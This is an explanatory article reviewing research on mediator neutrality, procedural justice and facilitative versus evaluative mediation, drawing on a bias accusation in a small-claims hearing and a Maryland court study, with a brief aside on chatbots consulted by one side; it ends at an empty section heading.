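# How neutral third parties lose standing in disputes, and what this means for AI assistants

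## What a neutral third party is and what its standing rests on

A neutral third party, or neutral for short, is a person, body or system outside a dispute that somebody asks to help resolve it without favouring a side. Court mediators, labour arbitrators and foreign governments have all done the job, and people now call AI assistants into their disputes as well. Most neutrals have little power of their own. A mediator cannot make anyone settle, and an arbitrator can usually issue a binding ruling only because the sides agreed beforehand to accept one. A neutral's usefulness therefore depends on its standing, which is the parties' continuing acceptance of it as fit for its role. (Lawyers also use the word for the right to bring a lawsuit, which is a different thing.)

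### One dispute, three roles

In *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010), Izumi describes a small-claims case she watched while qualifying as a mediator in Michigan. After a storm flooded their basement, a couple hired a carpet cleaner to dry and clean the carpet for $1,000 and paid half in advance. The carpet did not dry in the time he had promised, so the couple refused to pay the remaining $500. He sued for it, and they counterclaimed for the $500 they had already paid. The dispute depended largely on whether the couple had kept the basement door open. The cleaner said he had told them to keep it open so that air could circulate, and that he found it shut when he came back the next day. The couple said they had kept it open, except for a short while when they were preparing food and wanted to keep out the musty smell.

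Suppose a retired flooring contractor, whom neither side has met, is brought into this quarrel as a mediator. She helps the two sides reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. She might ask the cleaner what he would accept to settle, then ask the couple the same in another room. If they can't agree, the case goes to trial. If she were an arbitrator, she would decide the dispute herself. Both sides would agree in advance to be bound by her ruling, and she would hear the evidence about the door and rule on who owes what. If only the couple called her, to ask whether their counterclaim is any good, she would be an adviser to one side. She could tell them the claim is weak or help them word it better, and she would have no duty to the cleaner, not even to hear his side.

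She knows the same things about wet carpets in each role, but what the two sides have agreed to and may expect of her depends on the role. A cleaner who would gladly have accepted her ruling on Monday has good reason to refuse it if he learns that she coached the couple the day before.

### Neutrality, impartiality and what the parties see

A third party is neutral if it has no stake in the outcome and no tie to either side. This is a matter of its position, whereas impartiality is a matter of conduct and means treating the sides without favour. A mediator who is one party's cousin might run a fair session, and she would then be impartial without being neutral.

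The two mediators who handled the carpet case may have had the opposite problem. Nothing in Izumi's account suggests that they cared who got the $500. Yet after the joint session they remarked to each other that the couple had failed to keep the door open, which the couple denied, and they did not explore the point when they met each side in private. They ended the mediation in under an hour with no agreement. The mediators and the cleaner were white, and the couple were of Asian descent. Izumi, the only non-white observer, wondered whether race had played a part. She later described the case to three mediation academics, and none of them saw a concern about neutrality. One blamed poor skills, another blamed the waiting room full of other cases, and the third thought the mediators had made an ordinary judgement about who was more believable.

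The parties' perception is a separate matter, since the mediators made their remark out of the couple's hearing. Honeyman (1985), in *Patterns of Bias in Mediation*, wrote from experience as a mediator and arbitrator that actual bias can shape a mediator's proposals without anyone noticing, including the mediator. The mere appearance of bias can drive a party away from a mediator who has no idea that anything is wrong. The American 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which Izumi quotes, require mediators to act impartially and to avoid conduct that gives an appearance of partiality.

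Practitioners do not use these words consistently. Izumi cites interviews by Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin in which fourteen of fifteen mediators defined neutrality using the word "impartiality". *Neutrality in Irish mediation, one concept, different meanings* reports that clients and their mediators both stress neutrality but emphasise different things in it. So a party who complains that a mediator "isn't neutral" may mean that the mediator has a friend on the other side, wants a particular result, or let the other side talk for longer, and each complaint needs a different answer.

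### Standing and its loss

A party that no longer accepts a neutral may complain to the body that appointed her or ask for someone else. Honeyman observed that it may also quietly return to direct negotiation, so that the mediator never gets a chance to answer the suspicion. If the neutral has only given advice, the party can ignore it, and if she has issued a ruling, the losing side can challenge it. Because some of these reactions are silent, an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a neutral still has standing.

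Sometimes a party keeps the neutral in place and uses it against the other side. Honeyman cites the autobiography of the novelist Graham Greene, who endured an hour of shellfire beside the Suez Canal and blamed the United Nations' mediation machinery. Greene thought Egypt was staging brief bouts of shooting because it could count on the UN to stop them before they got out of hand. Mediators find this tactic hard to counter, because a party that can block a settlement can also wreck the talks if the mediator exposes it. The mediator may therefore end up covering for that party, and if the other side notices, it has a grievance against the mediator too.

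### Why people accept decisions that go against them

Neutral third parties such as arbitrators disappoint one side with nearly every ruling, but they do not lose that side's acceptance each time. Research on procedural justice, meaning how fair people find the process behind a decision, offers an explanation.

The research began with laboratory experiments that the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, students faced a charge of business espionage in a made-up case. Some were tried under an "adversary" procedure, in which each side had its own advocate, and others under an "inquisitorial" one, in which a single neutral investigator presented the facts. Both the accused and the onlookers favoured the adversary procedure. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997) summarises the early experiments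 as showing that people judge a procedure fairer when it lets them express their views and argue their case, even when the outcome goes against them. Researchers call this opportunity "voice".

In a 1977 *Book Review*, Diamond and Zeisel doubted that college students could stand in for adult litigants. They also thought the inquisitorial trials in the experiments sometimes parodied European courts, where opposing lawyers also contest the evidence. This weakens the book's argument that Anglo-American trials are better. It weakens the finding about voice less, but that finding still needed testing on people with a real stake in the outcome.

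*The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* (Tyler, 1984) reports telephone interviews with 121 defendants after their cases in traffic or misdemeanour court in Evanston, Illinois. About a third had got off, and more than half had received a fine, probation or a suspended jail sentence. The interviewers asked how the result compared with what the defendants had expected and with what other people got, how fair the result was, and how "just and impartial" the procedures had been. Outcomes alone accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in defendants' opinions of the judge, and the two fairness judgements alone for 70 per cent. Adding outcomes to the fairness judgements did not improve the prediction. Defendants tended to call the procedure fair when they thought the judge was unbiased and had taken enough time over their case.

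Outcomes still mattered indirectly, because defendants who did better than they expected were more willing to call the process fair. Tyler also warned that his data could not establish cause and effect, since people who already thought well of the courts may have been more inclined to feel fairly treated. Another weakness is that two of the six questions used to measure a defendant's opinion of the judge were about the judge's fairness, which must inflate the link between fairness and that opinion. A separate question, about how good a job the courts were doing, avoided this overlap and showed the same pattern more weakly, with fairness adding 15 points to the prediction and outcomes adding nothing.

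In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993) studied people and companies in American federal lawsuits that the court had sent to non-binding arbitration. The litigants could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their choice depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on the award, whether the researchers measured the award objectively or by the litigants' own view of it. Companies relied on fairness as heavily as individuals did. Their decision to accept or reject the award is about as direct a measure of standing as the field has, because the litigants were acting on a ruling, not just giving an opinion of the arbitrator, and rejecting it meant going to trial.

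Why should a hearing matter to somebody who then loses? Thibaut and Walker thought of voice as a form of control over the process. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed in 1988 that people also look to procedures for signs of whether their group counts them as full members. In 1992 they named three things that people look for in an authority:

- trust in its motives, meaning a belief that it considers their needs and is trying to be fair;
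- respect, meaning that it treats them with the dignity due to a full member of the group;
- neutrality, by which they meant even-handed decisions based on an open and accurate assessment of the facts.

(Their original word for respect was "standing", in the sense of the party's own status, which is almost the reverse of a neutral's standing with the parties.)

Lind, Tyler and Huo tested the theory by asking 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall real quarrels, and then asking American and Japanese students to rate ways of handling an invented one. The three relational judgements appeared to account for the effect of voice. Trust in motives was also more closely tied to perceived fairness when a third party was involved than when the two sides dealt with each other directly. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a third party takes power away from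 the disputants, who then have reason to question its motives. Even a mediator, whose suggestions either side may refuse, puts strong social pressure on one side by siding with the other.

At least one experiment has clearly failed to support the theory. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993) tested whether perceiving a procedure as fair causes people to see the institution as more legitimate, and found no evidence that it does. Fair treatment may lead people to accept a particular ruling without doing much for the reputation of the institution that made it.

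### The objection that nobody is neutral

Several mediation scholars think neutrality is the wrong thing to ask of mediators. One reason is that mediators cannot set aside their own experience and values. Hussein (2025), in *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?*, reports the argument that even a slight nod or a choice of word can reveal a mediator's influence. A more serious objection is that neutrality can conflict with fairness when one party has more power than the other. Hilary Astor, an Australian legal scholar quoted in Bogdanoski (2009), *The 'Neutral' Mediator's Perennial Dilemma*, argued that mediators may have to address such an imbalance to make the mediation fair, and that doing so conflicts with being neutral. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, drew on a study of community mediators to argue that the standard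 of neutrality could make existing inequalities worse. Bernard Mayer, author of *Beyond Neutrality* (2004), holds that people in conflict often want guidance and support that a strictly neutral mediator cannot give.

These writers would replace neutrality with different things. According to Douglas's *Neutrality in Mediation* (2008), Astor would have mediators maximise the parties' control. Mulcahy wants a debate about partiality as an ethical standard, and Hussein takes this to mean that mediators declare their biases so that the parties can allow for them. Mayer leans towards advocacy, which Hussein interprets as making sure that a disadvantaged party has a say, without championing its demands. But Mayer does not entirely reject the promise of neutrality. In a passage that Izumi quotes, he writes that mediators who call themselves neutral commit to not intentionally promoting one party's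 interests at the other's expense, whether or not pure neutrality exists.

In *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, Stulberg (2012) argues against the critics that justice requires a mediator to be neutral about outcomes, and that a mediator can be. The ten Brisbane mediators whom Douglas interviewed also kept neutrality as a guide, which they made sense of by insisting that the dispute belonged to the parties. One of them told her, "I don't own the problem. I don't own the solution."

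Some of this disagreement goes away if neutrality only means having no financial stake in the outcome and not pushing for a particular result. Everyone has a point of view, but plenty of people could meet that standard in a dispute over a carpet. The double bind is harder to resolve, because a mediator who helps the weaker side needs the stronger side to tolerate it. Honeyman warned that if mediators ignored real differences in power, stronger parties would gain little from mediation and would soon avoid it. Declaring a bias in advance is honest and lets a party object early, but that party can still leave.

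### Three questions to ask of any neutral

A neutral third party's standing depends largely on who invited it, whose side it seems to be on, and whether it gives judgments or only helps the parties talk.

A third party enters a dispute by invitation, which can come from both sides, from one side or from an outside body. Honeyman thought that the parties rarely pick a mediator together, contrary to what most people assume, because doing so takes a good deal of trust to begin with. In a case he invented to show the consequences, the UN Secretary-General sends Ibsen, a former newspaper editor with no link to either country, to mediate a border clash. The president whose country has lost a village fears that the UN, which will not send troops, will press for terms that give the village up. The prime minister whose country has gained it fears that Ibsen will leak to the press to build pressure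 to hand it back. Ibsen has not yet done anything, and each leader's doubts come from the organisation that sent him.

Experimenters studying biased mediation have distinguished two forms of perceived alignment. General alignment is a third party's existing ties to one side, or interests it shares with that side. Overt support is favour it shows during the dispute, in what it says or recommends. A disputant can know about a tie from the start and accept the neutral anyway, which is one reason Honeyman wanted mediators to disclose friendships and past associations, but disputants discover overt support only once the process is under way.

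A neutral in a facilitative role helps the parties talk and find their own solution, without judging the merits. In an evaluative role, it gives an opinion on who is right, what a claim is worth or what the outcome should be. Bogdanoski describes the facilitative mediator as controlling the process but leaving the content to the parties and proposing no options herself, while an evaluative mediator tells them how a court would probably rule. Mediators disagree about whether someone who does that is still neutral. The two roles are also harder to separate in practice. Honeyman pointed out that both sides could often accept more than one deal, so a mediator who starts probing the parties' reasoning or developing proposals has to choose which possibilities to emphasise. She can greatly influence the result this way without giving an opinion on who is right.

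## A mediator accused of bias in a small-claims hearing

People who suspect a mediator of bias rarely say so during the session, so most research on the subject has relied on surveys and interviews. *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) draws on a recording of a session in which one party accused the mediator of favouring the other. The session was one of thirty videotaped for a study of how disputants reach agreement. The mediator was an experienced professional who had worked for several years at a city-run centre in the American Midwest. She said nobody had ever accused her of bias before.

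The researchers transcribed the talk in detail, including interruptions and overlaps, and looked for what led up to the complaint. They did not try to settle whether the mediator was biased.

### From the first story to the accusation

Sheila and Doreen knew each other from working at a restaurant. Sheila said she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player and had got neither back. She had no document to prove the loan, but she had taped a phone call in which, she said, Doreen's boyfriend Andrew admitted they still had the CD player. She offered to play the tape, but the mediator told her that wasn't necessary. When Sheila finished, the mediator assured her she could respond to anything Doreen said.

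Doreen denied having the money or the CD player. She said she had befriended Sheila out of pity and wanted to end the friendship because Sheila stole and had a history of violence. She thought the claim was Sheila's way of getting back into her life. She also said that Sheila recorded everything, and that the taped call could date from any of the earlier times when Doreen had borrowed the player.

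The mediator then returned to Sheila and asked mostly about how the quarrel had affected her. She told both women that the aim was to reach an outcome that satisfied them both, whereas a court would consider only proof. She then asked Sheila for proof, and Sheila offered the tape again. This time the mediator said she was welcome to play it.

Doreen objected to the tape and accused the mediator of bias. She asked why the mediator kept saying how stressful this must be for Sheila but never said the same to her. The mediator apologised if she seemed to be playing favourites, but denied that she was. When Doreen repeated the question, the mediator retorted by asking why she had used any of her words with one woman and not the other, and added, "I'm just doing my job. I'm not on one side or another."

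Doreen then said the mediator had claimed not to be worried about emotions, probably misremembering the remark about courts. The mediator denied saying so and pointed out that she had given Doreen "ample time to talk". Doreen answered that Sheila had gotten two turns. They kept arguing until the mediator ended the hearing because of the accusation.

Doreen complained about sympathy and speaking time, but she did so just after the mediator had changed her mind about the tape. Garcia and colleagues mainly emphasize unequal treatment earlier in the hearing, but the reversal may have mattered more than they allow. The mediator had told Doreen that she had "a very, very easy job" because she did not have to believe or disbelieve anybody. Asking for proof made the mediator look more like a judge, and the only proof offered was Sheila's. Doreen may also have hoped that an accusation would keep the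 tape out. The article reports no interview with her, so readers can only infer her reasons.

### How the mediator treated the two women

By then the mediator had been speaking to the two women differently for some time, as her wording at four comparable points shows.

| Point in the hearing | Sheila | Doreen |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to speak | "What's been going on?" | "Why don't we give Doreen a chance to respond", and to tell "what happened as she sees it" |
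| Summary of her story | "You haven't seen the two hundred and fifty dollars? Or your CD player?" | "So you're saying that you're a very honest person" |
| Chance to add something | "OK, anything else?" | "Is there anything new that you want to tell me right now" |
| Response to distress | "It must really frustrate you" | A complaint that she was repeating herself |

The mediator was looking at Sheila while introducing Doreen's turn, so "we" seemed to mean the mediator and Sheila. "As she sees it" marked Doreen's account as one person's version, but the mediator hadn't described Sheila's account that way. Right after summing up Sheila's story, the mediator asked her whether she had a receipt for the CD player. Nobody had disputed that the player existed, so the question seemed to be about its value, as if the mediator had already accepted the rest of Sheila's story.

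The mediator also questioned the two women differently. Sheila started hesitantly, and the mediator helped her along by asking whether the two had been good friends and whether they met outside work. Doreen spoke fluently and got little response until well into her story, when the mediator began to test it. Doreen mentioned letters that Sheila had sent her, and the mediator established that there was only one. After interrupting Doreen, the mediator told her "Let me finish." She asked whether Doreen thought Sheila was doing all this "simply" to get back into her life, and when Doreen said yes, the mediator asked how that would happen.

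Later the mediator reminded Doreen that Sheila had something on a tape. In earlier work, Garcia had called this kind of move "replacing the disputant", which means arguing one party's case to the other in that party's place. It can be useful when the parties are in separate rooms, but Sheila was sitting there and could have made the point herself.

Towards the end of her story, Doreen talked about her five children and three grandchildren, and about "all this stress" that Sheila was putting on her. The mediator replied that she had already heard several times about Sheila's taping. Doreen received no sympathy for her stress, which makes the later accusation easier to understand. Doreen then said she wasn't angry with Sheila and only wanted a separation, but the mediator cut her off and turned back to Sheila. This was both a slight and a missed opportunity, since Doreen had just said what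 she wanted from the mediation.

Some of these readings are less secure than others. People often say "So you're saying" to check that they have understood. Garcia and colleagues argue that it can also convey doubt, and cite research on emergency call-takers, who wrote "caller claims" in their reports when they were sceptical. They also rely on the mediator's tone of voice, which a reader of the transcript cannot check. The case that the mediator treated the parties unequally rests on how often the differences went in the same direction.

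### Help that nobody announced

The researchers think the mediator was probably trying to help the party who seemed weaker. At the start, Sheila fiddled with her clothes and belongings, avoided eye contact and spoke in a flat, mechanical voice. Doreen sat calmly, watched the mediator and nodded along. A mediator could easily conclude that Sheila would struggle to take part and that Doreen would manage.

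Mediators call this kind of help "empowerment", and many see it as part of being neutral. *Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) describes two ideas of neutrality found in the mediator interviews that Izumi cites. One is impartiality. The other is keeping an equal distance from both parties, which can require a mediator to support one of them for a while to correct an imbalance. Doreen's mediator may have thought she was making the hearing fairer by supporting Sheila.

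Doreen had no way of knowing this. Mediators usually explain at the start how a session will run, but they rarely mention that they may give one side extra help. The other side then sees the help without the reason for it, so it may suspect favouritism, and it cannot correct the mediator if the reason is mistaken. If the mediator had said that she would help Sheila because Sheila seemed to find it hard to speak, Doreen might have agreed, or she might have said that she was under strain too. Garcia and colleagues suspect that the mediator underestimated Doreen's feelings because Doreen hid them better. They add that privately deciding to support one party can strengthen any partiality a mediator already feels.

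The underlying problem is that the mediator speaks to two audiences at once. While the mediator talks to one party, the other listens for what each remark implies about her. Sheila complained that Doreen had treated her badly, so sympathy for Sheila sounded like criticism of Doreen, who had not yet given her side. The usual rule against interrupting makes this worse, because the listener may have to sit through a long conversation between her opponent and the mediator without objecting. News interviewers have a similar difficulty with panels. Clayman (2002) points out that an interviewer's treatment of successive guests can be compared for signs of favouritism, which makes neutrality harder to maintain than with a single guest.

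Parties can start comparing how a mediator treats them before anyone has told their side. Stokoe (2026), in *Narratives in the Wild*, describes a mediation between three residents of a sheltered housing development over flowers and bushes in their shared garden. While one of the two mediators is explaining that nobody should interrupt, a resident called Gary interrupts to agree. The mediator carries on without asking the other two whether they agree. Gary soon interrupts again to accuse one of them of destroying his £250 bike. Stokoe argues that the parties are already learning that when one person interrupts, the mediators will not necessarily give the others the same chance to speak. This is an analyst's reading of a very small moment, and the other residents may not have minded. But ignoring a friendly interruption is natural, so a mediator could make this mistake without preferring Gary.

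### The advantage of telling the first story

Doreen also spoke second, which Cobb and Rifkin argue is a disadvantage in itself. The first speaker presents herself as having behaved well and the other party as at fault. The mediator, trying to be helpful, takes up the issues this story has raised. The second speaker then has to answer charges on those issues, and she remains the accused unless the mediator helps her establish a different account of what the quarrel is about.

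Their evidence came from the mediator interviews and more than thirty taped sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts. They used discourse analysis to trace how each party's story developed and whose version the conversation came to centre on. Cobb's *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* describes thirty of the project's sessions in more detail. They took place at five centres, and courts had referred 26 of the cases. Thirteen were family conflicts, four concerned schools, and thirteen were quarrels between neighbours or between customers and businesses.

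In 24 of the 30 cases, the second person to speak simply refuted or denied the first person's story. Cobb and Rifkin concluded that, "if our data are reliable", one party often cannot establish itself as legitimate. The same number of cases ended in an agreement during the session, so a settlement does not prove that both sides got their story across.

The figure of 24 does not show that speaking order was the cause. The person who brought the complaint often goes first, and someone accused of keeping another person's money will probably deny it whether she speaks first or second. To separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of being accused, researchers would have to let the accused party go first in some sessions and compare the results. The finding still describes a real difficulty for mediators, who have to hear somebody first. The difficulty is greater for a third party that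 hears only one account, as a chatbot usually does when one side consults it.

Doreen's hearing supports the argument's claim about mediators better than its claim about second speakers. Doreen did more than deny the debt. She said Sheila would not accept that their friendship was over and was using the lawsuit to stay in touch. This may have been untrue, but it was a complete account of the dispute, with its own motive and injured party. The mediator used Sheila's story to question Doreen's, but never the reverse. So a mediator may treat a second speaker's account as a defence even when it explains the whole dispute.

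### How far the case can be generalised

Garcia and colleagues studied this hearing because it included a complaint. They had 29 other recordings from the same project but did not check them for similar differences in treatment. If mediators in those sessions also asked one side gentler questions and nobody objected, something else would have to explain Doreen's reaction. The researchers proposed a more direct test, in which parties would watch a video of their own session and stop it wherever they felt something had gone wrong. This would link particular remarks to what the parties thought of them.

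A later study, *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard, 2019), surveyed parties as well as mediators from 35 real sessions at community mediation centres. The same researchers' earlier review, *Future directions in neutrality research*, had found that studies of neutrality largely left out the parties' views. It had also suggested that symmetry (equal treatment of the parties) and transparency (the mediator explaining what she has done or is about to do) might shape those views.

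Parties who saw more symmetry or more transparency also rated their mediator as more neutral, but symmetry appeared to matter more. Only symmetry was also associated with greater satisfaction with the process. This fits Doreen's complaint, which was about a difference in treatment. It gives less support to the idea that a mediator can treat people differently as long as she explains why.

The parties overwhelmingly thought their mediators had been neutral, but the mediators rated their own neutrality even higher. This gap suggests that a mediator's confidence in her own fairness, which Doreen's mediator certainly had, is a poor guide to how she comes across.

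Neither speaking order nor how long each party talked correlated significantly with how equally the parties felt they were treated, which goes against part of the account so far. Doreen complained that Sheila had two turns, but perhaps turns matter to people mainly when they already suspect the mediator. The result does not refute Cobb and Rifkin, because the first story told could shape a session without the parties noticing.

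The study notes that its sample was small and that selection may have biased it. With 35 sessions, it could easily have missed a modest effect of speaking order. Few parties were unhappy, so it provides little evidence about how a mediator loses a party's acceptance. The link between symmetry and neutrality is only a correlation.

### What the mediator could have done

Treating Sheila and Doreen identically would not have worked. Sheila needed help to get started and Doreen didn't. Garcia and colleagues instead suggest making the treatment more alike where there is no reason for a difference, and explaining the differences that remain. Several of their suggestions need only a change of wording or a few extra minutes:

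- Tell both parties at the start how many turns they will get, and why one of them is going first. If no rule decides the order, toss a coin.
- Let each party make a short statement before either tells the full story, so that the mediator can judge who needs help after hearing both.
- Introduce the second story in the same terms as the first. For Doreen they propose, "Now, it is Doreen's turn to tell me what happened."
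- Warn both parties that the help may differ, with words such as "I may have to treat you differently at times".
- Leave it to the parties to criticise each other's stories, and let the listener write down her objections or briefly register them.

They also consider a larger change, in which the two parties build a single timeline together. In a dispute over a car repair, the customer would describe bringing the car in, the garage would describe what its technician found, and the mediator would mark on a board where their accounts differ. This would remove much of the advantage of speaking first, but it would give two angry people more chances to argue. The usual format, in which each side tells its story separately, is meant to prevent that.

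Announcing help can also cause problems. The researchers admit that publicly discussing one party's weaknesses may not be feasible or desirable, and Sheila might well have resented hearing that she seemed to need assistance. Stokoe studied several hundred calls from people enquiring about mediation and found that the way mediators explained and displayed their impartiality could also discourage callers from going ahead. In one call, a woman murmured agreement when the mediator said that someone would come and hear her side, but fell silent on learning that her neighbour would get a similar appointment. After the mediator added that the neighbour could refuse, the caller asked whether there was anyone else she could ring.

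When Doreen accused her of bias, the mediator made the mistake of denying it without giving Doreen any reason to believe her. She said, "I'm not on one side or another," which a biased mediator would also say. Garcia and colleagues think she might have done better to explain why she had been concerned about Sheila's stress and had asked about her feelings. For instance, she could have told Doreen that she asked about feelings because they sometimes get in the way of a settlement, that she should have asked Doreen too, and that she would like to do so now. In response to the complaint about two turns, she could simply have offered Doreen another one.

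The argument did more damage than the first denial because it turned the mediator into Doreen's opponent. The researchers suggest that the mediator could have called a time-out to discuss the complaint calmly, or held a caucus, which is a private meeting between a mediator and one party. In private, the mediator could have spoken more openly about why she thought Sheila needed help, and Doreen could have explained what she had found unfair. Nobody has tested whether either step would have saved the hearing. A caucus would also have left Sheila outside the room, wondering what the mediator was saying to Doreen, so the mediator would have needed to tell Sheila the reason for the meeting and offer her one as well.

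## Facilitative and evaluative mediators in the Maryland courts

Doreen's mediator ended up in an argument without saying which woman was right. Many mediators give an opinion, or at least tell the parties what a claim is worth. The profession has argued since the 1990s about whether they should.

### Riskin's grid

The American law professor Leonard Riskin supplied most of the terms for this argument. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), he proposed a grid for classifying mediators, which he thought would help people choose one. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other from a narrow to a broad definition of the problem, which gives four types. In the dispute over the wet carpet, a narrow evaluative mediator might tell the couple that a judge would probably make them pay half of what the cleaner wanted. A narrow facilitative mediator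 would ask each side how it expected a judge to treat the evidence about the door. A broad facilitative mediator might ask both sides what else was bothering them, and learn that the cleaner was worried about his reputation. A broad evaluative mediator who knew this might recommend that he clean the carpet again and that the couple pay in full.

According to Tennessee Courts (2008), Riskin at first thought that the grid also showed how much control the parties would keep over the outcome. But mediators do not keep to one style. *What works in alternative dispute resolution?* (Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, 2019) cites Roselle Wissler's review of 27 studies of civil mediation, which found that mediators who called themselves facilitative still assessed the case, predicted the result or suggested terms in up to a third of cases.

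Riskin (2003), in *Decisionmaking in Mediation*, moved away from labelling mediators and asked who influences each decision. He separated decisions about the settlement from decisions about procedure, and recognised that influence can shift during a session. The Red Velvet Lawyer's *The Who of Mediation* (2013), a mediator's blog post, suggests that he may have been reacting to an increasingly shrill quarrel over which style was best. His revised framework is more useful than the original for examining standing because it covers the kind of control over procedure that Doreen's mediator had.

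### Whether a mediator should evaluate at all

Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love objected to the evaluative half of the original grid. In *Mapping Mediation* (1998), they accepted that many mediators predict what a court would do when necessary, and that a process mixing the two roles can be useful, but they did not want it called mediation. The name tells people what they are agreeing to. Someone who expects help with a conversation and then hears that her case is weak is being judged by someone she never accepted as a judge. Stulberg's view that a mediator must be neutral about outcomes leads to a similar conclusion, since a mediator who estimates what a claim is worth has taken a position on the outcome.

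Evaluation may also discourage the candor a mediator needs from the parties. If they expect her to assess the case, they have a reason to argue their side and hide its weak points.

The main reply is that people who use mediation, especially lawyers, want the mediator's opinion. The American Bar Association Section of Dispute Resolution's *Task Force on Improving the Quality of Mediation* reports on focus groups and 109 questionnaires from 2006 and 2007, in which users and mediators gave their views on privately mediated civil cases. Among users, 95 per cent thought an analysis of the case's strengths and weaknesses would help in about half or more of their cases, and 84 per cent thought the same of a recommended settlement. Only 38 per cent of mediators thought recommending a settlement would help that often.

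A lawyer may want a mediator's opinion for reasons the client doesn't share. Mediators told the task force about lawyers who privately asked them to lower a client's expectations and then, in front of the client, forcefully made the arguments that had raised them, leaving the mediator to deliver the bad news. The task force also interviewed thirteen former parties. Eight of the eleven who gave a view objected to a mediator telling them what to do, such as to accept an offer.

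The survey included few people like these. Lawyers made up 94 per cent of respondents, and only 3 per cent regularly represented plaintiffs. Even so, nearly half of the users thought it was sometimes wrong for a mediator to assess the strengths and weaknesses of a case. The survey gives good grounds for evaluation between experienced lawyers who understand what the mediator is offering, but it provides little evidence about a tenant in a small-claims court who has no lawyer and may not realise that the mediator's figure is only an opinion.

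### What an honest figure asks of each side

Suppose a plaintiff expects $80,000, the defendant offers $20,000, and the mediator tells them both that the claim is worth $35,000. To settle at that figure, the plaintiff would have to come down by $45,000 and the defendant would have to go up by $15,000, so the plaintiff may well conclude that the mediator is on the defendant's side.

The mediator may have reached her figure fairly. If she thinks the plaintiff has an even chance of winning $70,000, she will value the claim at $35,000. She has accepted most of what the plaintiff says about the damages, but the plaintiff is likely to notice only the final number.

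Legal costs give both sides a reason to settle, but they don't remove the imbalance. If a trial would cost each side $10,000, going to court would leave the plaintiff with $25,000 on average and cost the defendant $45,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both sides than a trial. To reach that range, the plaintiff must give up at least $35,000 and the defendant only $5,000.

The imbalance depends on the opening positions as well as the mediator's opinion. If the plaintiff had asked for $50,000, each side would have had to concede $15,000 to reach the same figure. In the original dispute, the mediator could try to look impartial by suggesting the midpoint of $50,000, but that is $15,000 more than she thinks the claim is worth, and splitting the difference rewards whoever starts with the more extreme number. An honest valuation will match the midpoint only by chance, so a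 mediator who gives one should expect it to disappoint one side more than the other.

### How the Maryland researchers watched mediators at work

The Maryland Judiciary commissioned *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a study in which researchers sat in on sessions to observe mediators' techniques. Lorig Charkoudian led the research, which covers 116 cases and 269 people in Baltimore City and three counties. The parties had come to court for a trial, often over a small claim or a tenancy, and had agreed to try to settle first. Some of the sessions were settlement conferences run by attorneys, but most of the report's analysis groups them with the mediations.

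The parties filled in one questionnaire before the session and another after they finished in court. Researchers called them about four months later and checked the court records after a year.

Two observers attended each session and recorded what the mediator and the parties did, using a list of defined behaviours. The sixteen mediator behaviours included asking a closed factual question and giving a legal assessment, such as a prediction about what might happen in court. The observers trained until their results agreed at least 80 per cent of the time, and the team checked them again after six months. The researchers then calculated each behaviour's share of a mediator's recorded actions.

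Next they used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding behaviours that tend to occur together. It produced three groups:

- eliciting, which meant asking the parties for solutions, summarising their ideas and asking how those might work;
- reflecting, which meant putting a party's feelings and underlying interests into words;
- offering, which meant giving the mediator's own opinions and solutions.

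The team measured caucusing separately, as a share of the session's total time.

The mediators chose how to behave, and the researchers compared sessions that had more of a given behaviour with sessions that had less. They adjusted for other differences, such as the parties' attitudes beforehand, how the parties acted during the session, whether anyone had called the police over the dispute, and whether the session ended in agreement.

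| More of this behaviour | Right after the session | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | More agreements; parties felt they understood each other better and that the mediator controlled the result less | Parties more often said they had changed their approach to conflict; fewer cases returned to court for enforcement |
| Reflecting | Parties more often said the other side had taken responsibility, and gained confidence that they could talk and make a difference | No significant link |
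| Offering | No significant link | Parties were less satisfied with the outcome, less likely to recommend the process and less likely to have changed their approach to conflict |
| Caucusing | Parties felt more pressure and powerlessness, and were less satisfied | Parties showed less consideration for each other; more cases returned to court for enforcement |

### What the results say about opinions

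The most relevant result for standing is that the parties did not rate mediators who offered more opinions and solutions significantly worse. The researchers based this rating on several answers combined into one score, including whether the mediator had listened, shown respect and seemed to take sides.

This is weak evidence that opinions are harmless. The observers counted a mediator's view of the dispute as an opinion, but they also counted remarks about her own experience, her description of the process, praise for both parties and finishing somebody's sentence. In the analysis of reactions right after the session, the score for offering depended more on how few closed questions the mediator asked than on how many opinions she gave. Open support for one party had its own code, which the observers almost never used. The measure was too broad to show how a plaintiff reacts to hearing a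 specific figure such as "$35,000."

The long-term results look worse for mediators who give opinions, but these results also have problems. The researchers reached only 114 of the 269 people, and were more likely to reach those who felt the mediator had listened to them. They also recalculated the groups of behaviours for this smaller sample, and the new score for offering gave opinions much more weight and included legal assessments. The parties may have become less satisfied with their settlements over time, or the new score may have been better at detecting opinions.

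The link between eliciting and agreement may partly reflect how eliciting was scored. The score counted a mediator's summary of what the parties had agreed, and even the act of handing them a written agreement, so sessions that ended in agreement would score higher even if eliciting had done nothing to bring it about. This problem is less likely to explain the lower rate of return to court, because that analysis adjusted for whether there was an agreement.

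The researchers recommended that the court discourage mediators from giving opinions and from relying heavily on caucuses. This recommendation follows partly from the programme's goals, which included helping the parties develop their own solutions. The programme also described its sessions as facilitative, inclusive or transformative, and none of those words would lead a party to expect the mediator's opinion. Parties might have accepted the same opinions more readily in a programme that advertised them.

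### Opinions, directions and private meetings in custody cases

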